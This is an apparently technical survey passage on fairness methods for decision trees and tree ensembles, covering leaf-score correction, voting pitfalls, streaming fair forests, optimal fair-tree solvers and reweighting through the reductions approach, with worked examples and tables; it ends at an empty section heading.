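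To give a tree equal means, Fitzsimons and colleagues leave its splits alone and adjust the scores in its leaves. Let y_j be the score in leaf j, and let z_j be the share of group a that lands in the leaf minus the share of group b. The new score is

y_j − z_j · (Σ z_i y_i) / (Σ z_i²)

The sum Σ z_i y_i is the tree's gap in mean scores. The formula removes the gap with the smallest total squared change to the leaf scores, and it leaves a leaf alone if both groups reach it equally often. (The 2018 paper prints a plus sign in place of the minus, which would double the gap. The follow-up, *Intersectionality* (Fitzsimons, Osborne and Roberts, 2018), has the correct sign.)

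Take a tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Share of men | Share of women | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The mean score was 0.64 for men and 0.49 for women, and it is now 0.565 for both. But the tree has lost nearly all its ability to rank applicants. Applicants in leaf 1 had the best repayment record but now score below those in leaf 2.

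Fitzsimons and colleagues prove that, for a tree with L leaves, the expected squared change in the scores is at most 1/L of the variance in the leaf scores, or about 1% for 100 leaves. The proof assumes that the leaf scores and the group imbalances are unrelated, but a tree has a large gap precisely when they are related. In the example, the bound would be 33% and the actual change is 99%.

Their test on real data gave a milder result. They trained a forest of 20 trees to reproduce the COMPAS risk scores, which run up to 10, and corrected each tree. Before the correction, the mean score for defendants held out of training was 4.82 for African Americans and 3.26 for everyone else. Afterward it was 4.41 for both groups, and the typical prediction had moved by 0.8 points. The extension to several groups at once did similarly well in predicting the salaries of Illinois state employees. Before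 the correction, mean predictions ranged from $41,890 for female veterans to $52,777 for men who were not veterans. Afterward they were about $48,690 for all four combinations of sex and veteran status, and the typical error had risen from $12,086 to $12,772.

Equal means may be enough for predicting salaries, but they are not enough for a yes/no decision. In the COMPAS test, the two groups' score distributions still had quite different shapes after the correction, so a judge who treated everyone above 7 as high-risk could still flag one group more often.

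### How a vote can undo the fairness of its members

The problem is clearest when trees vote yes or no. Suppose three trees each accept one third of group a and one third of group b. Each row below stands for a third of a group.

| | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, first third | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| a, second third | no | no | no | refuse |
| a, last third | no | no | no | refuse |
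| b, first third | yes | no | no | refuse |
| b, second third | no | yes | no | refuse |
| b, last third | no | no | yes | refuse |

Every tree has a demographic parity gap of zero, but the forest accepts a third of group a and nobody in group b. The averaging result still holds, since the mean share of yes votes is one third in both groups. However, in group a the same third of people get all the yes votes, while in group b each person gets exactly one. If the lender required only one yes vote, the forest would accept all of group b and still only a third of group a.

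Larger forests allow larger gaps between the groups' acceptance rates. Suppose 101 trees each accept about 50.5% of both groups. If everyone in group a gets 51 votes, the majority vote accepts them all. If 2% of group b get all 101 votes and the rest get 50 each, the majority vote accepts only that 2%. Real trees are unlikely to vote in this pattern, but a method that checks one tree at a time does not rule it out. The same construction works for equal opportunity if both groups include only people who would repay.

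A forest's fairness depends on both each tree's own rates and how much the trees agree about each group. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data that contains few cases from a small group, so the trees probably disagree more about that group's members. This disagreement will tend to hurt the group if a typical tree accepts fewer than half of applicants, because fewer of the group's members will reach a majority, and to help it if a typical tree accepts more than half.

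The lender can avoid this problem by drawing one tree at random for each applicant instead of taking a vote, which makes the forest a randomized classifier. Each group in the table then has an acceptance rate of one third. The forest's gap is the average of the trees' gaps, as with mean scores. However, two identical applicants can get different answers, and the lender loses the accuracy gained by combining trees.

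### Choosing and weighting the trees

Raff and colleagues accounted for fairness when choosing each tree's splits, then averaged the trees' predictions as usual. Other methods account for it when selecting and weighting the models in the ensemble.

*A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents such a filter for a company that does not hold its customers' sensitive attributes. The company generates many models with random settings and sends their predictions to a third party that has the attributes. The third party computes the covariance between each model's predictions and group membership, which for two groups is proportional to the gap in mean scores. It then tells the company which models have a covariance below a limit ρ. The company learns a weight for each of these models, using only the labels.

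Distributed Fair Random Forest applies this kind of filter to trees, keeping a randomly built tree only if its own parity gap is small. The filter alone cannot prevent the failure in the table above, because all three trees have a parity gap of zero and would pass.

The combined model's fairness also depends on the weights. Hu and colleagues prove that if k models pass the filter, the covariance of their weighted sum is at most √k · ‖α‖ · ρ, where ‖α‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With 100 models and equal weights of 0.01, this bound is ρ, the same as for a single model. If each weight is instead 0.1 or −0.1, the bound is 10ρ, because small disparities that would cancel in a plain average can add up. Hu and colleagues therefore penalise large models during training, which they found more effective than penalising the weights directly.

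A further theorem turns the covariance limit into a limit on the demographic parity gap, but only if the same group is at least as likely as the other to clear every possible cut-off. The vote above doesn't meet that condition, because group b is more likely to pass when one vote is enough and group a is more likely to pass when two are needed. Hu and colleagues report that the condition held in most of their experiments, and that their filtered models were fairer and more accurate than existing fair methods on three datasets. The filtered models were linear and kernel methods, so the experiments provide little evidence of how well a filtered forest would do.

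In *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022) give evidence on how the choice of members affects fairness in ordinary ensembles. They collected 168 ensembles, most from Kaggle, a website where people share models and enter them in competitions. One ensemble, a vote among nine classifiers on the German Credit data, had a demographic parity gap of 20.3 points between men and women. Dropping its two boosted-tree models cut the gap to 14.8 points, although Gohar and colleagues found that both models were fair on their own. This is what we would expect from the counterexample, but the test set had only 300 people, so the result could owe a good deal to chance.

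The way an ensemble combines its members' predictions can affect fairness as much as the choice of members. Another ensemble, trained on Adult, combined a decision tree with a random forest, a logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The gap was 14 points when it averaged their probabilities and 7 when each member had one vote. The decision tree, whose predictions were the least fair, dominated the average because it only gave probabilities of 0 or 1. But switching to votes also lowered the F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds the positive cases, from 0.56 to 0.44, so part of the smaller gap probably came from identifying fewer high earners of either sex. In other ensembles, averaging probabilities was fairer.

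Gohar and colleagues also tested stacking, in which another model learns how to combine the members' predictions. Adding a second layer of members reduced the gap by 31.8% on average and accuracy by 6.5%, which they consider a modest loss. On the Adult dataset, a loss that large would erase about half of an ensemble's accuracy advantage over predicting that everyone is a low earner.

People also remove trees from a forest to make it smaller and faster. *Pruning Strategies in Random Forests* (Rahmati, 2025) compared four systematic ways of doing this with random removal on two datasets, one on income and one on travel time. Removing trees usually changed the size of an existing gap but not its direction. Ranking the trees and keeping the best caused the largest swings in fairness, while choosing trees by clustering had the most predictable effect. A bank should therefore measure the gap again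 after pruning a forest, though these results don't make pruning a fairness method.

The selection step in these methods does not directly control the gap in the forest's final decisions. EiFFFeL, by Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando (2022), flips the predictions of leaves after training to try to reach a chosen level of fairness for the whole forest.

### FARF and forests that learn from a stream

A fraud model may have to learn from transactions as they arrive, without storing them all. A Hoeffding tree does this by waiting at each leaf until it has seen enough cases to be statistically confident about the best question to ask next. FAHT, which Zhang and Ntoutsi introduced in 2019, is a fair version. It multiplies the information gain on the label by a fairness gain:

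fairness gain = |gap before the split| − Σ |gap in each new pile|

If men's approval rate in a pile is 20 points above women's, a question that produces two piles with gaps of 5 points has a fairness gain of 0.10. One that produces two gaps of 12 points has a gain of −0.04, which makes its whole score negative. Small piles count as much as large ones. When the fairness gain is exactly zero, the algorithm uses the information gain alone instead of multiplying the two. Because the fairness gain is at most 1, a question with zero gain therefore beats an equally informative one with a positive gain below 1. Exact zeros should be rare in real data.

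Zhang, Bifet and colleagues (2021), in *FARF*, built a random forest from such trees and added fairness at three further points:

- Each tree normally trains on a random number of copies of each new case, six on average. For men with the favourable label, FARF multiplies that number by the forest's current parity gap whenever the gap favours men.
- When accuracy or fairness drifts, a tree gets a standby replacement, which takes over once it is fairer.
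- Votes from fairer trees count for more.

The sampling rule's correction gets stronger as the gap closes, then stops abruptly when the gap reaches zero. At a gap of 20 points, the trees are trained on an average of 1.2 copies of each high-earning man, and at 1 point, only 0.06. Users who want a steadier correction can set a fixed multiplier instead. In the experiments, raising it increased both accuracy and the gap.

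Zhang and colleagues tested FARF on Adult and on a larger census dataset with the same task. They fed in the records one by one, ordered by race to imitate a changing population, and used sex as the sensitive attribute.

| | Adult: gap (points) | Accuracy | Census: gap (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streaming tree | 24.1 | 82.2% | 6.6 | 93.1% |
| FAHT | 17.2 | 81.6% | 3.6 | 93.1% |
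| Ordinary streaming forest | 24.2 | 84.5% | 6.6 | 94.2% |
| FARF without its sampling | 16.3 | 84.3% | 1.3 | 94.1% |
| FARF | 8.9 | 84.2% | 0.07 | 94.8% |

On Adult, a forest of fair trees with fair replacement and fair voting was only about one point fairer than the single FAHT tree. Adding the sampling rule nearly halved the gap. Training the trees on extra copies of high-earning women's records, as earlier methods had done, produced a gap of 19.4 points, worse than with no sampling. The forest's main benefit on Adult was accuracy, about 2.6 points above FAHT's.

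The Adult result is solid evidence that FARF can reduce the gap without giving everyone the same prediction, since predicting "low income" for everyone would be only about 75% accurate. The Census result is much weaker evidence because about 94% of the people in that dataset are low earners, so a constant classifier would have a gap of zero and nearly the same accuracy as FARF. Zhang and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of accuracy corrected for chance, which would normally show whether FARF does better than a constant classifier. But their value of 0.775 for FARF on Adult can't be ordinary kappa, which could be at most about 0.65 at FARF's accuracy on that dataset.

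The gap in these experiments is also cumulative from the start of the stream, so a period that favours men and a later one that favours women can cancel out. FARF's sampling rule uses the same cumulative gap. A regulator looking at one month of decisions could find a much larger gap than the one in the table.

### The effect of ordinary ensembling

Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary forest, trained without any fairness measure, was more accurate than an ordinary tree on both datasets, but its gap between groups was the same to within 0.03 points.

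The kind of ensemble can matter more. Among the ensembles that Gohar and colleagues collected, the typical demographic parity gap on Adult was between 17 and 20 points for every type. On the Titanic survival data, where women were much more likely to survive, the typical gap ranged from 65 points for XGBoost to 81 for AdaBoost, an older form of boosting that gives more weight to cases the previous trees got wrong. XGBoost and AdaBoost had almost the same accuracy, at 82% and 81%.

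Gohar and colleagues trace much of this to the depth of the trees. AdaBoost's default trees split the data only once, while XGBoost's can make up to six splits in a row. Sex is the most informative feature in the Titanic data, so a very shallow tree relies on it heavily, while a deeper one can also use other features. An XGBoost model limited to a depth of two was the least fair of the XGBoost models. When Gohar and colleagues gave both methods trees of depth six, AdaBoost became fairer than XGBoost on three of the four datasets, with no significant difference on German Credit. A lender who finds a large gap in a boosted model could therefore try deeper trees before a special algorithm, although whether this helps depends on whether the sensitive attribute, or a close proxy for it, is among the strongest predictors.

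Extra Trees, a variant of the random forest that picks thresholds at random, was less fair than an ordinary random forest on the same three datasets, though the difference on Adult was small.

Ko (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, found that combining several neural networks of the same design improved performance for minority groups, without using the sensitive attribute. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that such ensembles can make group fairness worse. The two findings are compatible because Ko measured performance for each group, while the later study compared groups using standard fairness measures. For example, if combining models raises the true positive rate from 70% to 80% in one group and from 60% to 65% in the other, both groups are better off, but the equal opportunity gap grows from 10 points to 15.

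## Can a solver find the most accurate tree that meets a fairness limit?

Fair split criteria and filters on a forest's trees control the final gap only indirectly. A solver can instead consider whole trees, compute each one's actual gap and return the most accurate tree within the limit. It can therefore find fair trees whose unbalanced splits cancel out, which fair split criteria miss. The search is difficult because there are so many possible trees. With 17 yes/no features, there are 17³ · 2⁴ = 78,608 ways to fill in a tree with two levels of questions, about 105 billion with three levels and about 2 × 10²³ with four.

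### Writing a tree as one optimisation problem

A mixed-integer programme consists of variables, some of which must be whole numbers, linear constraints on them and a linear quantity to maximise. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, write the tree as a network in which each person enters at the root and flows to exactly one exit. Here is a simplified version of their model, FairOCT, for a tree of depth 2. Node 1 is the root, nodes 2 and 3 are its left and right children, and the leaves are 4, 5, 6 and 7. Answering "no" sends a person left. Every variable is 0 or 1:

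- b_nf = 1 if node n tests feature f
- w_l = 1 if leaf l approves
- u_il = 1 if person i reaches leaf l and gets approval
- v_il = 1 if person i reaches leaf l and gets a refusal

The solver maximises the number of correct decisions, which is the sum of u_il over people who repaid plus the sum of v_il over people who defaulted. It must obey these constraints:

1. Each node tests one feature: Σ_f b_nf = 1.
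2. Each person takes one of the eight exits: Σ_l (u_il + v_il) = 1.
3. People go where their answers send them. Leaf 5 is left of node 1 and right of node 2, so u_i5 + v_i5 can be at most the sum of b_1f over the features where person i's answer is no, and at most the sum of b_2f over those where it is yes. The other leaves have similar pairs.
4. Everyone in a leaf gets the same decision: u_il ≤ w_l and v_il ≤ 1 − w_l.
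5. The demographic parity gap is at most δ:

−δ ≤ (1/N_a) Σ_{i in a} Σ_l u_il − (1/N_b) Σ_{i in b} Σ_l u_il ≤ δ

The last constraint is linear because the group sizes N_a and N_b are fixed. For equal opportunity, both the sums and the group sizes include only people who repaid. The constraint needs no surrogate because u_il records the decision itself.

(As printed, Jo and colleagues' second constraint says "at most 1". That would let the solver leave misclassified people out of the fairness count at no cost. Their text says that everyone reaches exactly one exit, so anyone reimplementing the model should use an equals sign.)

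The solver first lets the variables take fractional values, so that half a person can go left at a split. The solution to this easier problem gives an upper bound on the accuracy of any tree that meets the fairness limit. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, with one variable fixed at 0 in the first and at 1 in the second, and computes a new bound for each. It keeps splitting cases this way, discarding any whose bound is no better than the accuracy of the best tree found so far. When no cases remain, the solver has proved that the best tree it found is optimal.

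Most of the programme's variables represent people's paths through the tree. For one version of the Adult data, with 45,222 people and 17 features, the programme has 361,776 of these variables and 55 for the tree itself. This formulation is awkward because it uses so many variables to choose among 78,608 possible trees.

### Hours for a tree with three questions

Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, penalise discrimination instead of setting a limit on it. Their solver minimises the error rate plus λ times an index of discrimination. They define one index for demographic parity, but their experiments use another, which checks whether outcomes differ by group among the people most similar to each individual on the non-sensitive features. The results therefore provide little evidence about demographic parity.

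Aghaei and colleagues trained on samples of 1,000 to 5,000 people with a five-hour limit. The average run took between 4.4 and 5.1 hours, so many runs must have stopped without proving their tree optimal. They argue that training time rarely matters for socially sensitive decisions and that the solver typically finds a nearly optimal tree early. That is reasonable for a bail tool retrained once a year, but without a proof the solver is just a slow heuristic. Their trees were slightly more accurate than Kamiran's greedy trees. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović report in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (2022) other researchers' objection that the method is often barely more accurate than a constant classifier.

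The flow model came from *Strong Optimal Classification Trees* (2021), which attributes the earlier approach's slowness to a weak formulation. A formulation is weak when the version with fractions gives bounds far above what any real tree can achieve, so the solver can discard very little. For trees with a single question, Jo and colleagues found that the flow model was 15 to 100 times faster than the 2019 model.

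It was still slow. With a three-hour time limit, depth-2 trees took an average of 50 minutes on COMPAS, 1.8 hours on German Credit and 2.3 hours on Adult, even though Jo and colleagues cut Adult's training data to 2,700 people. At depth 3, nearly every run hit the time limit. Kamiran's greedy method took under five seconds.

Jo and colleagues found that the solver's trees were more accurate on new data than relabelled greedy trees of the same depth at the same demographic parity gap. The average difference was 1.6 points for greedy trees grown with ordinary information gain, 1.7 for those grown with Kamiran's difference and 2.8 for those grown with the sum. The sum did worst of the three, although Kamiran had found that it worked best with relabelling. This is probably because the trees had only four or eight leaves, which gave the relabelling step few to choose from.

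The solver is also more flexible. Jo and colleagues used it to limit the gap among defendants with the same number of prior crimes, which none of the methods they compared it with could do.

### Why a fairness limit ties the subtrees together

Dynamic programming solves each small part of a problem once and stores the answer. It suits trees when accuracy is the only goal, because once the root's question is fixed, the left and right subtrees can be optimized separately. If there are 1,000 possible subtrees on each side, the algorithm can find the best of each by checking 2,000 subtrees instead of a million pairs.

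With a fairness limit on the whole tree, the algorithm can no longer choose the left and right subtrees independently. Suppose one left subtree makes 30 errors and adds 20 points to the gap in men's favour, while another makes 35 errors and adds nothing. If the right subtree favours women by 20 points, the gaps cancel and the first is the better choice. If the right subtree is balanced, the first may put the tree over the limit.

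Van der Linden and colleagues' algorithm, DPF, keeps both, but it also calculates how much the rest of the tree could still change the gap. Say that 70% of men and 70% of women go left at the root. The right side then holds 30% of each group, so it can shift the gap by at most 30 points either way. Consider two left subtrees under a limit of 5 points:

- One approves 60% of all men and 20% of all women, for a gap of 40 points. The final gap must be between 10 and 70, so DPF discards this subtree.
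- One approves 45% of men and 25% of women, for a gap of 20 points. The final gap could be anywhere from −10 to 50, so this subtree stays.

DPF also discards a subtree A if another subtree B makes no more errors and B's largest possible final gap is no larger than A's smallest possible final gap. These bounds on the gap tighten during the search. A subtree on the right could in principle approve every man and no woman, but real subtrees with one or two questions seldom come close. Once DPF has solved one side, it can base the bounds on the gaps that actual subtrees produce there.

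Van der Linden and colleagues compared DPF with FairOCT on 12 datasets, with a demographic parity limit of 1 point and a time limit of one hour. Six of them give a fair picture:

| | People | Yes/no features | FairOCT, depth 2 | DPF, depth 2 | DPF, depth 3 | DPF, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student maths grades | 395 | 55 | 284 s | < 1 s | < 1 s | 24 s |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 69 | > 1 hour | < 1 s | 2 s | 741 s |
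| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | > 1 hour | < 1 s | < 1 s | 9 s |
| Adult | 45,222 | 17 | > 1 hour | < 1 s | < 1 s | 1,012 s |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 58 | > 1 hour | < 1 s | 5 s | > 1 hour |
| KDD census | 284,556 | 117 | out of memory | < 1 s | 32 s | > 1 hour |

DPF's running time barely depends on the number of people but grows exponentially with the number of features. At depth 4, it solved eight of the 12 datasets within an hour, but only four with its pruning switched off.

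The same team found a neater way to state the limit in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023). Requiring men's approval rate to exceed women's by at most δ is the same as requiring

(share of men approved) + (share of women refused) ≤ 1 + δ

and a second inequality with the groups swapped covers the opposite case. Each leaf can only add to these totals, so they work like budgets. In the example above, the first subtree approves 60% of men and refuses 50% of women, for a total of 110%. That is over the budget of 105%, and nothing elsewhere in the tree can bring it down. The second subtree has used 90%. Whichever right subtree the algorithm later chooses, a left subtree with fewer errors and lower totals on both budgets is always better, so it can solve the two sides separately again, provided it keeps every subtree that no other beats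 on all three numbers.

This more general algorithm, STreeD, also handles equal opportunity, which no earlier optimal dynamic programme did. It took one second for Adult at depth 3 and 50 seconds for German Credit. It is usually somewhat slower than DPF for demographic parity.

### The accuracy cost at the optimum

When a greedy fair tree loses accuracy, the loss may come from the algorithm rather than the fairness limit. With an optimal tree, any loss on the training data is due to the limit, for trees of that size. The supplementary material to *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees* (2022) gives figures for trees of depth 3. The greedy trees in these figures use Kamiran's sum and relabelling, and both fair methods had a limit of 5 points in training.

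| | Majority guess: accuracy | No limit: accuracy (gap) | Optimal fair tree: accuracy (gap) | Greedy fair tree: accuracy (gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.2% | 83.4% (17.8) | 80.4% (5.1) | 78.0% (1.9) |
| Dutch census | 52.4% | 81.4% (14.1) | 77.4% (5.0) | 68.2% (0.6) |
| COMPAS | 54.5% | 66.7% (16.4) | 59.1% (4.6) | 55.6% (1.1) |
| German Credit | 70.0% | 75.3% (5.5) | 70.3% (2.1) | 70.3% (0.9) |

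The figures without a limit are for the training data and those for the fair trees are for new data, so the differences overstate how much the limit reduces accuracy. For Adult and the Dutch census the overstatement should be small, because a tree with eight leaves can hardly overfit data on tens of thousands of people. Cutting the gap to about 5 points therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 3 points on Adult and 4 on the Dutch census. On COMPAS, the fair tree lost more than half of the ordinary tree's advantage over guessing the majority outcome. The German Credit result is uninformative, since neither fair tree did noticeably better than calling everyone a good risk.

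The optimal trees were much more accurate than the greedy ones on Adult, COMPAS and the Dutch census, but their fairness gaps were also close to the permitted limit. Relabelling flips whole leaves and often overshoots, so the greedy trees lost some of their accuracy by reducing the gap more than required. The greedy trees' accuracy on the Dutch census had a standard deviation of 10.9 points, which suggests that some runs failed badly. The lead of 1.6 to 2.8 points that Jo and colleagues measured at equal gaps is a better estimate of how much accuracy optimality adds.

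DPF can also return all the trade-offs between accuracy and the gap that no other tree improves on. For COMPAS at depth 2, it found all 29 in about 0.12 seconds. If adjusting a penalty weight makes a lender's gap jump from 12 points to 1, the lender can check this list for a tree of the same depth with a gap in between.

### Rule lists, individual fairness and a language model

FairCORELS (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) adds a fairness limit to CORELS, the exact search for rule lists. It builds each list from the top, and later rules can't change cases that earlier rules have decided. The errors so far are therefore a lower bound on the errors of the finished list, so the algorithm can abandon many lists early. Fairness gives no such simple bound because, as with subtrees, a list that starts out unfair may be fair once it is complete. In later work, the group used integer programming to check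 whether the undecided cases could still bring a list within the limit while keeping it accurate enough to be worth considering. Rule lists are even easier to read than small trees, but the search finds only the best list that uses the candidate rules it is given.

FATT, by Ranzato, Urban and Zanella (2021), trains trees for individual fairness, which requires similar people to get the same decision. The user defines "similar", for example as differing only in sex, or in sex and slightly in age. To check one person, the method passes the whole range of similar people through the tree at once and finds which leaves they can reach. If all of those leaves make the same decision, the tree is proved fair for that person. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines trees, keeping those that score well on accuracy and on this test. It isn't guaranteed to find the best tree. Individual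 fairness is also quite different from group fairness. A tree that doesn't split on sex treats people who differ only in sex identically, but it can still have a large demographic parity gap if it splits on income. If a tree instead equalises approval rates by applying a stricter income threshold to men, two people who differ only in sex could get different decisions.

In *Talking Trees*, Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues (2025) replaced the solver with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The model works in Python with tools for viewing a tree, pruning branches, selecting the cases that reach a node and attaching new subtrees. It gets up to 20 rounds of editing and testing, which take at most ten minutes and cost up to $0.30 per tree. The finished tree makes predictions without the language model.

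Yakushev and colleagues asked GPT-5 to correct for gender bias on Adult. The resulting tree had much smaller demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps than the one GPT-5 built without that request. Its AUC was somewhat lower, but still higher than that of an ordinary tuned tree. This is encouraging for a one-sentence instruction, though Yakushev and colleagues call it a coarse initial exploration. The instruction sets no limit on the gap, so a lender who needs a gap below 5 points must measure each tree and perhaps ask again. GPT-5 has also surely read about gender bias in Adult, one of the most studied datasets in the field, and might do worse on a bank's private records. Yakushev and colleagues say that optimal-tree methods cannot accommodate fairness constraints, but FairOCT and DPF do. Comparing GPT-5's tree with DPF's at the same gap would have been more informative than comparing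 it with an ordinary tree.

### What the guarantee covers

A proof of optimality holds only for the training data and the features the algorithm receives. On new data, the fairness gap can exceed the limit. DPF and STreeD need yes/no features, so someone must choose the cut-offs for age or income beforehand. Reducing Adult to 17 features allows few cut-offs, and a greedy tree that chooses its own could in principle beat the tree proved optimal.

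The trees are optimal for accuracy, which is a poor goal when one outcome is rare. Van der Linden and colleagues left two datasets out of their experiments because even the best tree of depth 3 was almost the same as predicting the majority outcome for everyone. STreeD can maximise the F1 score instead of accuracy, and its theory allows users to combine such a goal with a fairness limit.

None of these exact methods trains a random forest or a boosted ensemble. In an ensemble, each decision depends on every tree, so a mixed-integer programme would have to track every person through all the trees, and dynamic programming could no longer just add up the errors in each branch. A lender could compute many optimal fair trees on different samples and let them vote, but the vote could be unfair even if every tree is fair.

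Quintanilla and Van Horebeek consider the 2019 approach mathematically neat but of limited practical use, because its trees are so shallow. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, the best of the more complex models, which included forests and neural networks trained with other fairness methods, were on average 4.2 points more accurate than FairOCT's trees at equal gaps. The real difference is probably somewhat smaller, since FairOCT was compared with the best of many alternatives. Still, a lender who doesn't need a readable model would probably gain more accuracy by switching to a forest than by making a small tree optimal. The exception is when the limit is very strict, because FairOCT consistently found trees with gaps below 5 points and the other methods rarely did.

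## Can an unmodified learner be made fair by reweighting its training data?

Most tree learners accept a weight for each training case, so a lender can influence a random forest or a boosted model without changing its code, although choosing the weights is hard. The learner counts a person with weight 1.4 as 1.4 people when scoring splits and setting the prediction for each leaf.

### Weights set once, before training

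Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, gave each person a weight that depends only on group and label:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / (share of people with both)

In their example, four of five men and two of five women who applied for jobs were successful. The formula gives a successful man a weight of 0.75, an unsuccessful man 2, a successful woman 1.5 and an unsuccessful woman 0.67. The weighted success rate is then 60% for both sexes. For learners that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some cases and drop others to the same effect.

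A model trained on reweighted data can still favour men, as it can after any other repair to the data, for instance by splitting on whether someone has a degree if more men have one. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) combined five kinds of learner with several methods that repair the data before training, and found that the results varied noticeably between learners.

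### A price on the gap

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, by Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, chooses the weights by training a model, measuring its fairness gap, adjusting the weights and training again. The starting point is a single number that combines error and unfairness, the Lagrangian. For a lender who wants group a's approval rate to exceed group b's by at most δ, it is

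L = error rate + λ · (approval rate in a − approval rate in b − δ)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight given to unfairness relative to error. At λ = 0.2, a five-point reduction in the gap between groups offsets a one-point loss of accuracy.

Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the method finds it through a game. One player, the learner, picks a model that makes L as small as possible. The other picks λ to make L as large as possible, which means a high price when the gap exceeds δ and a price of zero when it doesn't. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice, and the learner's choice is the most accurate one that meets the limit. (A second multiplier covers gaps in group b's favour.)

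The learner's half of the game is an ordinary weighted training problem. With 1,000 past applicants, 500 in each group, each wrong decision adds 1/1,000 to the error rate. Each approval in group a adds 1/500 to that group's approval rate and so adds λ/500 to L, the same amount as 2λ wrong decisions. Each approval in group b subtracts that amount. If λ = 0.2, approving someone in group a adds as much to L as 0.4 wrong decisions, and approving someone in group b subtracts as much.

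Only the difference between the penalties for approving and refusing a person affects training. Each person can therefore go into the training data with the lower-penalty decision as their label and the size of the difference as their weight.

| | Cost of approval | Cost of refusal | Label and weight at λ = 0.2 | Label and weight at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, repaid | 0.4 | 1 | approve, 0.6 | refuse, 0.2 |
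| Group a, defaulted | 1.4 | 0 | refuse, 1.4 | refuse, 2.2 |
| Group b, repaid | −0.4 | 1 | approve, 1.4 | approve, 2.2 |
| Group b, defaulted | 0.6 | 0 | refuse, 0.6 | approve, 0.2 |

(The two cost columns are for λ = 0.2.)

Suppose a leaf holds ten people from group a, six of whom repaid. An ordinary tree approves all ten. With the new weights, the six who repaid count as 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 votes for approval and the other four count as 4 × 1.4 = 5.6 votes for refusal, so the tree refuses all ten. In a leaf with equal numbers from both groups and the same repayment rate in each, the adjustments cancel. The weights therefore change decisions mainly in leaves where one group dominates.

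With λ = 0.2, a perfect learner that is given each person's group approves people in group a when their chance of repaying is above 70% and people in group b when it is above 30%. At λ = 0.6, everyone in group a is labeled "refuse" and everyone in group b is labeled "approve", so a learner that is given the group would approve all of b and none of a. Values of λ this high are useful only when the learner can't distinguish the groups well and so needs a stronger correction.

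The same derivation works for equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds, with adjustments that depend on the true outcome as well as the group. It doesn't work for definitions that compare people who received the same decision, such as a rule that approved applicants in both groups must repay at the same rate.

### The exponentiated-gradient algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues find the equilibrium with exponentiated gradient, a standard method from game theory. The lender chooses a cap B on the sum of the multipliers, a step size η and an accuracy ν.

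1. Start a running score θ at zero for each constraint.
2. Turn the scores into multipliers: λ_k = B · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).
3. Work out the labels and weights for these multipliers, and train the learner on them.
4. Measure how far the new model exceeds each limit on the training data, and add η times that amount to the constraint's score. The amount is negative if the model is within the limit.
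5. Put all the models so far into a pool with equal probabilities, and average the multipliers so far. Stop if neither player could improve L by more than ν by changing their choice. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the first round, the multipliers for the two directions of the gap are equal and cancel out, so the first model is the same as one trained without the fairness constraint. If it favours group a, the penalty for approving people in group a increases in the next round.

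The result is a randomized classifier, which draws a model from the pool for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that its error on the training data is at most 2ν above that of the best randomized classifier within the limits, and that it exceeds each limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. New data adds a further error, which shrinks as the groups get larger. However, a forest that fits its training labels perfectly has an equalized odds gap of zero on the training data, so that constraint has no effect.

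The proof also gives an upper bound on the number of rounds. To guarantee an excess of about one point, B must be about 100. With ν = 0.01 and two groups, the bound for demographic parity is then 2.6 billion rounds. The algorithm can stop as soon as the check in step 5 succeeds, which must have happened far earlier in the experiments.

A lender should also know that Agarwal and colleagues limit the gap between each group's rate and the overall rate, not the gap between the groups. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of fact sheets on fairness methods, notes that if each group may differ from the overall rate by 5 points, the groups can differ from each other by up to 10.

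### When the learner falls short

The proof assumes that the learner finds the best possible model for every set of weights. Greedy tree learners don't guarantee this, and they choose splits by impurity rather than weighted error. Forests and boosted trees don't directly minimise weighted error either.

If the learner's model is never worse than the best one by more than some amount e, the same argument works with e added to the bound. But nobody knows e for a greedy tree on a real dataset. The stopping rule has the same weakness because it uses the same learner to check whether a better model exists. If the learner misses one, the algorithm may stop too early.

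The lender can still measure the pool's gap and error on the training data, so it will know if the pool misses the limit, but it can't tell whether a more accurate pool with the same gap exists. For small trees, an exact solver would satisfy the assumption. The weighted problem is also easier for that solver than a fairness limit on the whole tree, because each person's error now has a fixed weight and the solver can again optimise the left and right subtrees separately.

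The experiments suggest that the method works well without a perfect learner. Agarwal and colleagues tested it with logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS, a Dutch census and law students' bar exam results. On new data, it matched or beat the alternatives at almost every level of unfairness, within statistical uncertainty. One alternative, Kamiran and Calders' weights, had good accuracy for the level of unfairness it reached, but often left a substantial gap. Most methods could remove much of the gap with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch census. The experiments didn't include random forests, and every learner could use the sensitive attribute as a feature, which many lenders couldn't allow.

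### Why the output is a pool of models

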